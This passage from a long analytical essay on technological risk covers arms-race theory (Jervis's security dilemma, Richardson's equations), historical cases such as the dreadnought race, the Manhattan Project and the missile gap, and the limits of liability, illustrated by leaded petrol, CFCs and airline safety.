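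Planners may not even consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no advantage. The memorandum favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

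Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. In the assurance game described earlier, raising the payoff for restraint against a racing rival from 0 to 0.5 lowers the confidence an actor needs that its rival will show restraint from one half to one third. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, but supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union had the weapon first.

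Two features of military technology also matter: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether a state's rivals can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Jervis combines them into four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous. No state can protect itself without threatening others, and striking first pays. | The dilemma exists, but states may still be able to meet their security needs together. |
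| Offensive and defensive arms can be told apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, which gives warning. | Doubly stable. |

Jervis thinks that in most periods of history defence had the advantage, but the same arms could be used for attack and defence. The troops and mobile guns that support a fortress, for example, can also march on a neighbour. Europe before the First World War was more dangerous because its leaders believed that attack had a great advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. Jervis argues that they misunderstood the weapons they already owned. Had they understood them, the same decade would have been doubly stable, and even Germany could have made itself secure against enemies on both sides. A new technology that favours defence will therefore not calm governments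 unless they recognise the advantage.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* relays an objection from the political scientist Charles Glaser that making a rival less secure is not always harmful, because it may deter the rival from attacking. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides poorer and no safer. The response can also change war for the worse, as when German fears of French work on poison gas helped bring chemical weapons into the First World War. The article describes a similar risk in automation. If one state's forces make decisions faster than people can, its rivals may automate too to keep up, until none of them has much control over a battle.

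### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described this kind of spiral with two equations. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews the equations and later research on them.

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure fatigue, Richardson's term for the way the expense of existing arms discourages further growth. The terms *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which push a state to arm even if its rival has no arms.

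Suppose the first state permanently adds one unit of arms. Once the second state has adjusted, it holds *l*/*b* units more than before. The first state then adds *k*/*a* units for each of those, or *kl*/(*ab*) units in total. If this is less than 1, each round is smaller than the one before and the race settles down, but if it is more than 1, each round is larger and the race escalates without limit. The race is therefore stable when *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction.

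When the condition holds, setting both rates of change to zero gives *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*). With *a* = *b* = 1, *k* = *l* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 1, each state settles at 1.5/0.75, or 2. If *k* and *l* rise to 1.5 with everything else unchanged, the formula gives an impossible level of −2, and arms grow without limit. If both states start with no arms, the two cases diverge quickly.

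| Time | Each state's arms when *k* = *l* = 0.5 | Each state's arms when *k* = *l* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 107 |

A third state can destabilise an arms race that would be stable between any two. Suppose three states each have a fatigue of 1 and react to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any pair alone is stable, because the product of their fatigues (1) is greater than the product of their reaction strengths (0.36). With all three, each state's combined reaction to the other two is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue of 1, so all three keep arming without limit.

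Richardson tested the model on the military spending of Europe's two opposing alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the model predicts for an unstable race. But Smith points out that spending would also grow exponentially if each alliance were driven by its own arms industry, or if both were responding to a third party. Surveys of later statistical work find little evidence of any stable relationship of the kind Richardson proposed. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

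Richardson knew that his model left out a good deal. He called the equations a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think". They contain no budget limit, inventions, bargaining or war, so a runaway race could end in bankruptcy as easily as in fighting. They also leave out most of what happens inside a state, where pressures can cause haste even without a rival. While developing the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, the American military carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline.

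The equations also use a rival's true level of arms, although governments can respond only to their estimates of it. This omission matters more for what follows. If both states in the stable example overestimate each other's arms by 50%, each behaves as if its reaction coefficient were 0.75, and their arms levels settle at 4 instead of 2. If each believes the other has twice as many arms as it really has, the levels never settle.

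### The battleship race

Germany began building a large battle fleet under navy laws passed in 1898 and 1900. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete. This reduced the value of Britain's lead just as Germany was trying to catch up. Another German law in 1908 raised the pace of construction to four large ships a year.

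In this case, Britain and Germany really were racing each other. *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (Defence in Depth, 2016) argues that each recognised that the other could frustrate its plans, and built battleships in growing numbers to prevent that. Britain also followed a rule that its fleet should match the next two largest navies combined, which looks much like one of Richardson's reaction terms. But the rivalry does not explain every ship, as the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online notes that British construction continued to reflect the defence of a worldwide empire until war broke out.

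The fears on the two sides were not equal. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its fleet to use against Britain, but British leaders tended to forget that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy. The rivalry was partly a security dilemma and partly a real conflict of aims, and better information would have helped only with the dilemma.

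Britain had unusually good evidence about its rival for an arms race, because Germany published its naval programme and battleships take years to build in yards that people can see. Britain nevertheless panicked in 1909 over reports that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced. Ministers warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty wanted six new ships in 1909 and cabinet ministers who wanted to limit spending offered four, but Britain ended up with eight, including four "contingency" ships. Germany had promised some contracts to shipyards early, but the ships were not ready early, and it had nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Huntington cites the four contingency ships as a response to groundless fears.

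Those ships did help Britain to win. Admiral Tirpitz, who directed the German programme, had hoped Britain would be unable or unwilling to keep up, but by 1914 Britain had about 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. The race had already slackened in 1912, when Germany turned back to its army and its rivalry with France. The estimates were wrong there too. In 1914 Germany believed the French army had 121,000 more men than its own, and France believed the German army had 134,000 more than the French, although the two countries agreed about the size of everyone else's forces.

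### The wartime bomb project

The atomic bomb race was a race to invent a weapon, and Germany's rivals knew little about its work. They had good reason to worry in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and the German army was soon supporting uranium research. Because both sides kept their work secret, a lack of news from Germany could mean either that nothing was happening or that a great deal was.

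The German bomb effort stayed small. Early in 1942 the army concluded that it could not have a bomb in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. German physicists kept trying to build a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Also in 1942, the American project began expanding into an industrial enterprise that would employ over 100,000 people at once. For most of the war, then, the United States was racing against a German bomb project that it greatly overestimated.

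Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere also dates from the summer of 1942. An explosion might make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released more energy than the hot air lost, the reaction would sustain itself and spread. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist on the project, soon found that the air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Teller and two colleagues reached the same conclusion, even on assumptions chosen to favour ignition, in an analysis dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

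The calculation shows that a small group in a hurry took an extreme risk seriously enough to study it. Because the answer was reassuring, nobody had to choose between safety and speed, and it is unclear whether the race would have overridden a worse answer. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, later recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. An interviewer reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped at a risk of about three in a million. But these are recollections from long after the war, and Bethe insisted that there had never been a real chance of ignition.

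The months after the Allies learned that Germany was not close to a bomb are a better test of what drove the project. In November 1944 an American scientific intelligence team examined the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and found no sign that a bomb was near completion. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left in December after hearing that Germany had abandoned the attempt. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Work continued through Germany's surrender in May 1945, the first test in July and the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

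Rotblat later described why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some agreed with him but stayed because they feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on competition with Germany. Szilard also stayed, and argued unsuccessfully for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area.

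General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military leader, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. The Soviet Union was then an American ally with a small atomic programme and spies inside the project. It tested a bomb in 1949, and according to Bostrom it would have needed only another year or two without espionage. Participants were therefore racing different rivals, and news that ended one race did not end the project. A developer that says it is racing a particular rival may have other reasons to continue if that rival drops out, and outsiders will have trouble knowing this in advance.

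### The missile gap

The rocket that carried Sputnik into orbit had been designed as an intercontinental missile. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States, and the supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American intelligence repeatedly lowered its estimates of current and future Soviet missile numbers.

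| Date of American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| 1958 | 500 possible by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 at that time |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |
| Actual number in 1961 | about 4 |

The early estimates were based on what Soviet industry could produce, because American spy planes had covered only parts of the country and the United States did not know what it was producing. A reconnaissance satellite returned the first successful photographs in August 1960, and over the next year further images showed how few launch sites the Soviet Union had. By September 1961 the United States was ahead, with several dozen intercontinental missiles and about 80 missiles on submarines.

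Some institutions had an interest in overestimating Soviet strength. Huntington had already observed in 1958 that armed services inevitably overstate an opponent's strength, citing exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production that had helped persuade Congress in 1956 to give the Air Force an extra $900 million. In the missile dispute, the Air Force, which would operate the American land-based missiles, gave the highest estimates. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower and more accurate ones. A service's bias towards alarm therefore depends on whether alarm would help its own budget.

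Until 1961 the United States was largely building missiles to match its own projections of Soviet forces, while Soviet leaders claimed to be strong to hide how weak they were. The false belief in a Soviet lead helped to start a race that continued after the mistake was corrected. Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the Kennedy administration still sped up its missile programmes. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union tried to make up some of its disadvantage by placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962. It then built intercontinental missiles so quickly that by about 1970 it did lead the United States in the number of them.

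### Do arms races lead to war?

The battleship race preceded a war and the missile race did not, so we cannot tell from individual cases whether arms races are dangerous in general. Wallace made the first well-known attempt to count how often disputes became wars with and without an arms race. He took 99 serious disputes between major powers, calculated how fast each side's military spending had been growing, and multiplied the two growth rates to get an index that should be high only if both sides were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82 per cent). Of the other 71, 3 did (4 per cent).

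Critics found several faults in Wallace's study. He split each world war into disputes between pairs of countries, so a war between three allies and two enemies could count as six. Most of his support came from the world wars. His index could also be high when only one side was arming very fast, and other researchers could not reproduce it. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) corrected what he saw as errors in the coding and the index, and found that only 25 per cent of disputes after a mutual build-up escalated to war. Almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them. He concluded that mutual build-ups had no apparent relationship to escalation.

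Later work mostly falls between these positions. When researchers applied Diehl's measure to a broader set of 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 per cent). Disputes that followed an arms race were thus roughly three times as likely to become wars, while Wallace's figures imply nearly twenty times. Removing the controversial cases from the world wars did not change the finding.

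If arming sometimes frightens a rival into avoiding a confrontation, a list of disputes will omit those successes. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) therefore identified arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. Arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is evidence against the idea that they generally deter. The link remained after a statistical correction for the possibility that hostility causes both the arming and the fighting, though hostility is hard to measure. Nioutsikos objects that treating every mutual build-up between rivals as an arms race takes too little account of the rivals' motives, which distinguish a race from two states that happen to be arming at the same time.

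*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) examined 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending by itself was not followed by more conflict in the first few years. A 12 per cent increase in spending was associated with a 2 per cent lower chance of conflict ten years later. This reduction appeared in democracies and came mostly from fewer civil conflicts, while autocracies had a slightly higher risk. Joint spending by pairs of countries had no significant effect on direct fighting between them, but it was associated with less conflict over the longer run when conflict included indirect support for the other side's enemies. These results are compatible with those of Gibler and colleagues, because joint spending can rise without a race, and most of the conflicts in the newer data are civil wars. Benmelech and Monteiro also found that wars were deadlier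 after spending rose.

Huntington thought that a race was less likely to end in war the longer it lasted, and also if the rivals sought better weapons rather than more of them. A 1987 reprint of his essay lists how 12 of his 13 races ended. Five led to war after about five years on average, three ended in arms control after about eleven, and four petered out after about twenty. These averages are weaker support for his first claim than they appear to be, because war cuts a race short, so races that end in war will tend to be shorter even if length has no calming effect. The list also counts the Anglo-German naval race among those that petered out, although the two countries were at war two years later. With so few cases, classifying one race differently changes the averages noticeably.

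On balance, a mutual build-up between hostile states is a warning sign of war and probably adds some risk, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. The longest race on Huntington's list, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a war between them.

### Second-strike forces and luck

A second-strike force is one that can survive a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker. If both sides have such forces, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to launch in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. This stability depends less on how many missiles each side has than on whether the other side can destroy them.

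If two states each have 1,000 land-based missiles with one warhead apiece, and a warhead destroys its target half the time, an attacker that fires everything can expect to destroy 500 missiles. It then has none left, while its enemy has 500. If each missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire 200 missiles, aim two warheads at every enemy missile and expect to destroy 750, leaving it with 800 missiles against 250. The two arsenals were equal before the attack, but each state has a reason to attack first and to fear that the other will. This is why many arms controllers in the 1970s opposed accurate missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

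Submarines largely remove the problem. A land-based missile can either retaliate against cities or attack the other side's missiles, so an opponent cannot tell what it is for. Submarine-launched missiles are of little use against other submarines, and Jervis added that those of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. One side can therefore build more missile submarines without making the other's force less safe, so the other has no need to respond. In Richardson's equations, *k* and *l* fall towards zero. By the same reasoning, some defences are dangerous, since a state able to protect its cities from retaliation could attack more freely. This was part of the case for the agreements limiting missile defences.

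Jervis acknowledged two objections. Allies and opponents might see the larger arsenal as a sign of resolve, giving it political value even if it had no military value. And a state with more missiles might fight a limited nuclear war, gradually destroying its opponent's forces without attacking cities. He replied that both dangers depend heavily on beliefs. If the weaker side convincingly treats superiority as meaningless, the stronger side cannot safely act on its advantage.

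Both superpowers had missile submarines by the 1960s, yet the number of nuclear warheads kept growing and reached about 70,000 at its Cold War peak, a figure Bostrom cites. Secure retaliation probably did more to reduce the temptation to strike first than to end the accumulation of weapons. Reducing that temptation may have been the more important achievement, but it is less than Jervis's argument would lead one to expect. Pressures inside each state probably help explain why the buildup continued.

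These forces were not in place from the start. In the 1950s each side relied heavily on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could have destroyed. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable these weapons were, since they would have felt more pressure to strike first. It was luck that their ignorance had a calming effect, and it would be unwise to count on that happening again.

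Luck also seems to have helped in particular crises. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, the submarine's captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for use, and Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Other people might have stopped an attack in both cases if these two had not. But secure submarines could not have prevented either incident, because a second-strike force deters leaders from choosing to attack and does much less about faulty sensors or officers out of contact.

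It is hard to estimate how much luck was involved from the fact that no nuclear war has happened. If the annual risk had been 0.1 per cent since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 93 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been about 46 per cent, and at 3 per cent about 10 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore fairly strong evidence against an annual risk of 3 per cent or more, but it is only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent.

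## Profiting from a technology while others bear the harm

Even a monopolist with no ill will can do great damage if a technology is profitable and most of the harm falls on other people. This kind of exploitation differs from deliberate destruction, which requires ill will, and from racing, which requires rivals. In the basic racing model, a team with no competitors would choose complete safety, because it would suffer from a disaster like everyone else and would gain nothing by hurrying.

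The usual legal remedy is liability. If a court makes a firm pay for all the harm it does, the harm becomes one of the firm's own costs. But the most dangerous technologies can do more harm than any firm could pay for.

### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls injurers "judgment proof" if they cannot fully pay the damages they legally owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything they have.

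Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a plant with a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $100 million would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, ten times the cost of the precaution, so society should want the firm to take it. But the firm can lose only its own $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million, a tenth of the cost of the precaution. It will skip the precaution even if it knows that a court would hold it liable for all the harm. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $10 billion to lose.

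Limited assets also affect whether the firm runs the plant at all. If no precaution existed and the plant earned $200 million, the firm would run it, although the expected harm is five times the earnings.

The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell finds that negligence gives a firm with few assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees it from liability altogether. If the best available precaution halves the risk, it saves the firm $5 million in expected payments under strict liability and $10 million under negligence, so the firm would gain from an $8 million precaution only under negligence. The firm would not spend $100 million under either rule.

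The firm also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion, which is everything it owns, and 99 per cent of that would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution, the firm will spend $100 million to avoid a $1 billion premium. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the firm has even less reason to be careful because its own assets are no longer at risk. Insurers would also probably refuse to write a policy for $100 billion.

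Another option is to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can exclude firms that ought to operate. A chemical plant might have expected losses of only $100,000 but possible losses of several million. Its owner might be willing to pay the expected cost but still fail the asset test. Direct regulation can impose the missing precaution if the regulator knows what to require. But a firm that complies still does not pay for the remaining risk, so it may run too many plants.

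### Leaded petrol

In Shavell's model, victims can identify who harmed them. The makers of leaded petrol were among the richest companies in the United States and could have paid large damages. But they profited for half a century because the harm was so slow and widespread that hardly anyone could trace an illness to the fuel.

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a combustion fault that limited their power. Lead was already a notorious industrial poison. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) lists scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology among those who warned the company directly. In 1922 an executive at DuPont, the chemical company that would make the additive, described it as "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin", according to Smithsonian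 Magazine.

The makers of leaded petrol knew less about its exhaust. In October 1922 a chemistry professor warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably stay near the ground on busy streets, as Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously. They had no experimental data but were confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Midgley was in bed with lead poisoning when leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

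Midgley calculated that year that the additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Blending petrol with alcohol or benzene also prevented knocking. In 1925 company officials claimed that there was no practical alternative, though Kovarik quotes internal letters and memos in which they discussed several. These alternatives had drawbacks, and benzene is toxic too, but the companies were denying that options they had studied existed. Rivalry also played some part. In 1923 Irénée du Pont urged his company to treat the project like a war order, because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

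General Motors also gained control over the main safety study. It paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals, which gave the results the government's authority. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, asked for and got the right to approve the manuscripts. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters in case the letters reached the press.

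In October 1924, 5 of the 49 workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive died and 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms, by Rosner and Markowitz's count (Kovarik gives seven deaths). Newspapers uncovered more deaths at two other plants, and New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned sales. The Bureau of Mines released its reassuring findings the day after the last of the five deaths, and critics objected that General Motors had paid for them.

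The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. An Ethyl representative called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Ethyl then suspended sales while a committee of university scientists investigated. The committee studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported after seven months that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research.

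The government left research on lead to the industry, and Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, dominated it for the next forty years. He held that lead was harmless to adults below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, and that the public's levels were far lower. The serious challenge came from outside the field, from the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had found lead contaminating the samples he used to date the Earth. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead.

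By then General Motors no longer had a stake in the additive, having sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. It later favoured catalytic converters as the way to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins converters, and *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) gives this as the reason lead was removed from petrol. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also issued a rule in 1973 to protect health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes how Bridbord and Hanson drafted that rule, partly to reduce lead from older cars without converters. Industry witnesses said it would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery closed, purportedly because of the rule.

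Ethyl challenged the rule in court and finally lost in 1976. The EPA tightened the limits in steps, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. The average blood lead level of American children under six was 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s, and Kovarik puts the average in 1996 at 3.6. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. Algeria, the last, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a United Nations press release, estimates that the worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year.

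The companies did make their factories safer in the 1920s. Poisoning there was sudden and visible, and it had stopped sales. The exhaust harmed far more people, but its effects were slower and harder to see.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also led the General Motors work that produced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. They replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants, and were later used in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. CFC manufacturers, unlike the makers of leaded petrol, had no early warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Anyone who used a CFC spray can did a tiny amount of harm to everyone, much as in Bostrom's type 2b.

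DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, it lobbied for a delay of two or three years and warned of the cost to an industry that it said employed 200,000 Americans (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). A trade magazine even suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The industry also put at least $20 million into research at universities and government laboratories, but it never came to dominate the science as Ethyl had.

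Some American firms stopped using CFCs before a federal rule required it. In 1975 S. C. Johnson, a large consumer goods company, announced it would remove them from its spray cans. Competitors followed, and almost every American company had switched by the time the government banned non-essential uses in 1978. Consumers were boycotting the products, a few states were already acting, and the alternatives were cheaper. In most of Europe, where governments rejected such a ban, firms kept selling spray cans with CFCs.

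Refrigeration was harder because the substitutes cost more. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million looking for them in the late 1970s, but withdrew its support for the search when the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s. Its customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale. DuPont said in September 1986 that neither the market nor regulation had created the incentives to commercialise substitutes, and that with those incentives it could introduce them in volume within about five years.

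In the same statement, DuPont broke with other producers by supporting a worldwide limit on emissions. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont's own scientists had since concluded that growing production would deplete the ozone layer. The company also expected strict American regulation if it did nothing, and the earlier American ban on spray cans had cost it sales that European producers kept.

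Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also had a commercial motive for supporting limits on CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. A producer that switched alone would lose customers to rivals still selling CFCs, but a common rule would let the large producers switch together. Their customers could afford the higher price. CFCs cost at most $1.75 a kilogram, so even at ten times the price, a refrigerator that needed a kilogram would cost only about $16 more.

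In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by 2000, with trade barriers to pressure countries that stayed out. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still refused to stop production. An international panel then reported that ozone was already declining over populated areas. Three weeks after the chairman's refusal, DuPont called for a total phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). The new evidence clearly affected the timing, but the decision was easier because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986.

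With the treaty in place, producers competed to replace CFCs. DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, and it raced the British company ICI to produce a new refrigerant. Thirteen producers also shared the work of testing the toxicity of substitutes. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont. In 1990, governments agreed to end all CFC production and set up a fund to help poorer countries. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 the world had phased out 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controlled.

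The producers were still pursuing profit, which became clear when their interests again diverged from the public's. DuPont resisted early limits on HCFCs, substitutes that still damage the ozone layer, though less. HFCs, another group of substitutes, don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

The treaty on CFCs came 13 years after the warning about them, while a federal health rule on leaded petrol came 51 years after the first warnings. The CFC treaty came sooner partly because of independent science and the ozone hole, and partly because the leading producer expected to make money from the change. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that climate policy will have the same advantage, because the costs of cutting emissions will fall heavily on particular industries.

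### Why competing airlines became safe

Airlines compete fiercely and could save money by skimping on maintenance or training. Yet the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. After February 2009, U.S. passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without a crash that killed more than one person.

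Airlines cannot hide a crash, and public investigators publish its causes. But visibility can't be the whole explanation, since car crashes are visible too and killed more than 50,000 Americans a year around 1970. Car makers could blame drivers, much as Midgley blamed careless workers for the factory poisonings, whereas an airline employs its pilots, so even their mistakes count against it.

Most people who die in airline crashes are the airline's own passengers and crew. Passengers can choose another airline or stay at home, and pilots have an obvious interest in the condition of the aircraft. This seems to matter, because aviation has a worse record on harm to people who are not on board. Airlines' total carbon dioxide emissions grew for decades. The American ban on leaded fuel in 1996 exempted aircraft, as Kovarik notes, and many small piston-engined planes continued to burn it. Still,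 passengers cannot inspect an engine, and fatal crashes are now too rare to show them which of two good airlines is safer.

Large damages seem to have mattered less to airline safety. The Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty, generally limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death on an international flight to about $8,300. Later agreements raised the limit, but it stayed low on many routes for decades while flying became much safer.

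Insurers probably help make airlines more careful, because they can learn from accident reports and charge a careless airline more. Shavell expects compulsory insurance to improve care when insurers can do this. Insurers can also cover the damage from an ordinary crash. But in the attacks of 11 September 2001, airliners did far greater damage on the ground. Insurers soon gave notice that they were cancelling most cover for such damage from war and terrorism, and governments had to provide cover instead.

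Regulation best explains why competition did not make flying less safe. Leaders of the American aviation industry asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought a frightened public would not fly. A crash at one airline hurts the others too, so each benefits when its competitors have to be careful. In 1978 Congress let airlines set their own fares and routes but kept the safety rules. Competition grew, and the accident rate continued to fall. Better aircraft account for part of that decline, but the decline is still good evidence that price competition need not make a well-regulated industry more dangerous.

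Regulation failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model, and the American regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Flight-control software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people, and the aircraft stayed in service between them. The crashes cost Boeing over $20 billion. The prospect of such a loss had not made the company careful enough, even though the victims were its customers' passengers and plane crashes are highly visible.

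### What a new technology would need

A dangerous new technology could become safe the way aviation did if its accidents happened early, had causes that investigators could find, and were small enough for firms and insurers to pay for. Victims would also need a way to put pressure on the firm, as customers, employees or people able to sue, and an outside body would need to be able to check the precautions that customers cannot see. The plant in the earlier example does not meet the size condition, because its first accident does $100 billion of harm and there may be no smaller ones to learn from.

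When harm is slow or falls on strangers, the history of CFCs is a better guide. Phasing them out required evidence that the producers did not control, a rule that applied to competitors alike, and substitutes that the producers could sell at a profit. Three industries are too few to show that all these conditions are necessary. But both successes had independent investigation and enforceable rules, while leaded petrol had neither for most of its history.

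If a technology's first serious accident could be a catastrophe, the rules would need to be in place before it happened. Relying on firms to hold back voluntarily would be risky. Ethyl suspended sales in 1925, but only temporarily and after deaths and local bans. The American makers of spray cans gave up CFCs for good before federal law required it, but their customers were already leaving and the alternative was cheaper.

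## How dangerous technology spreads

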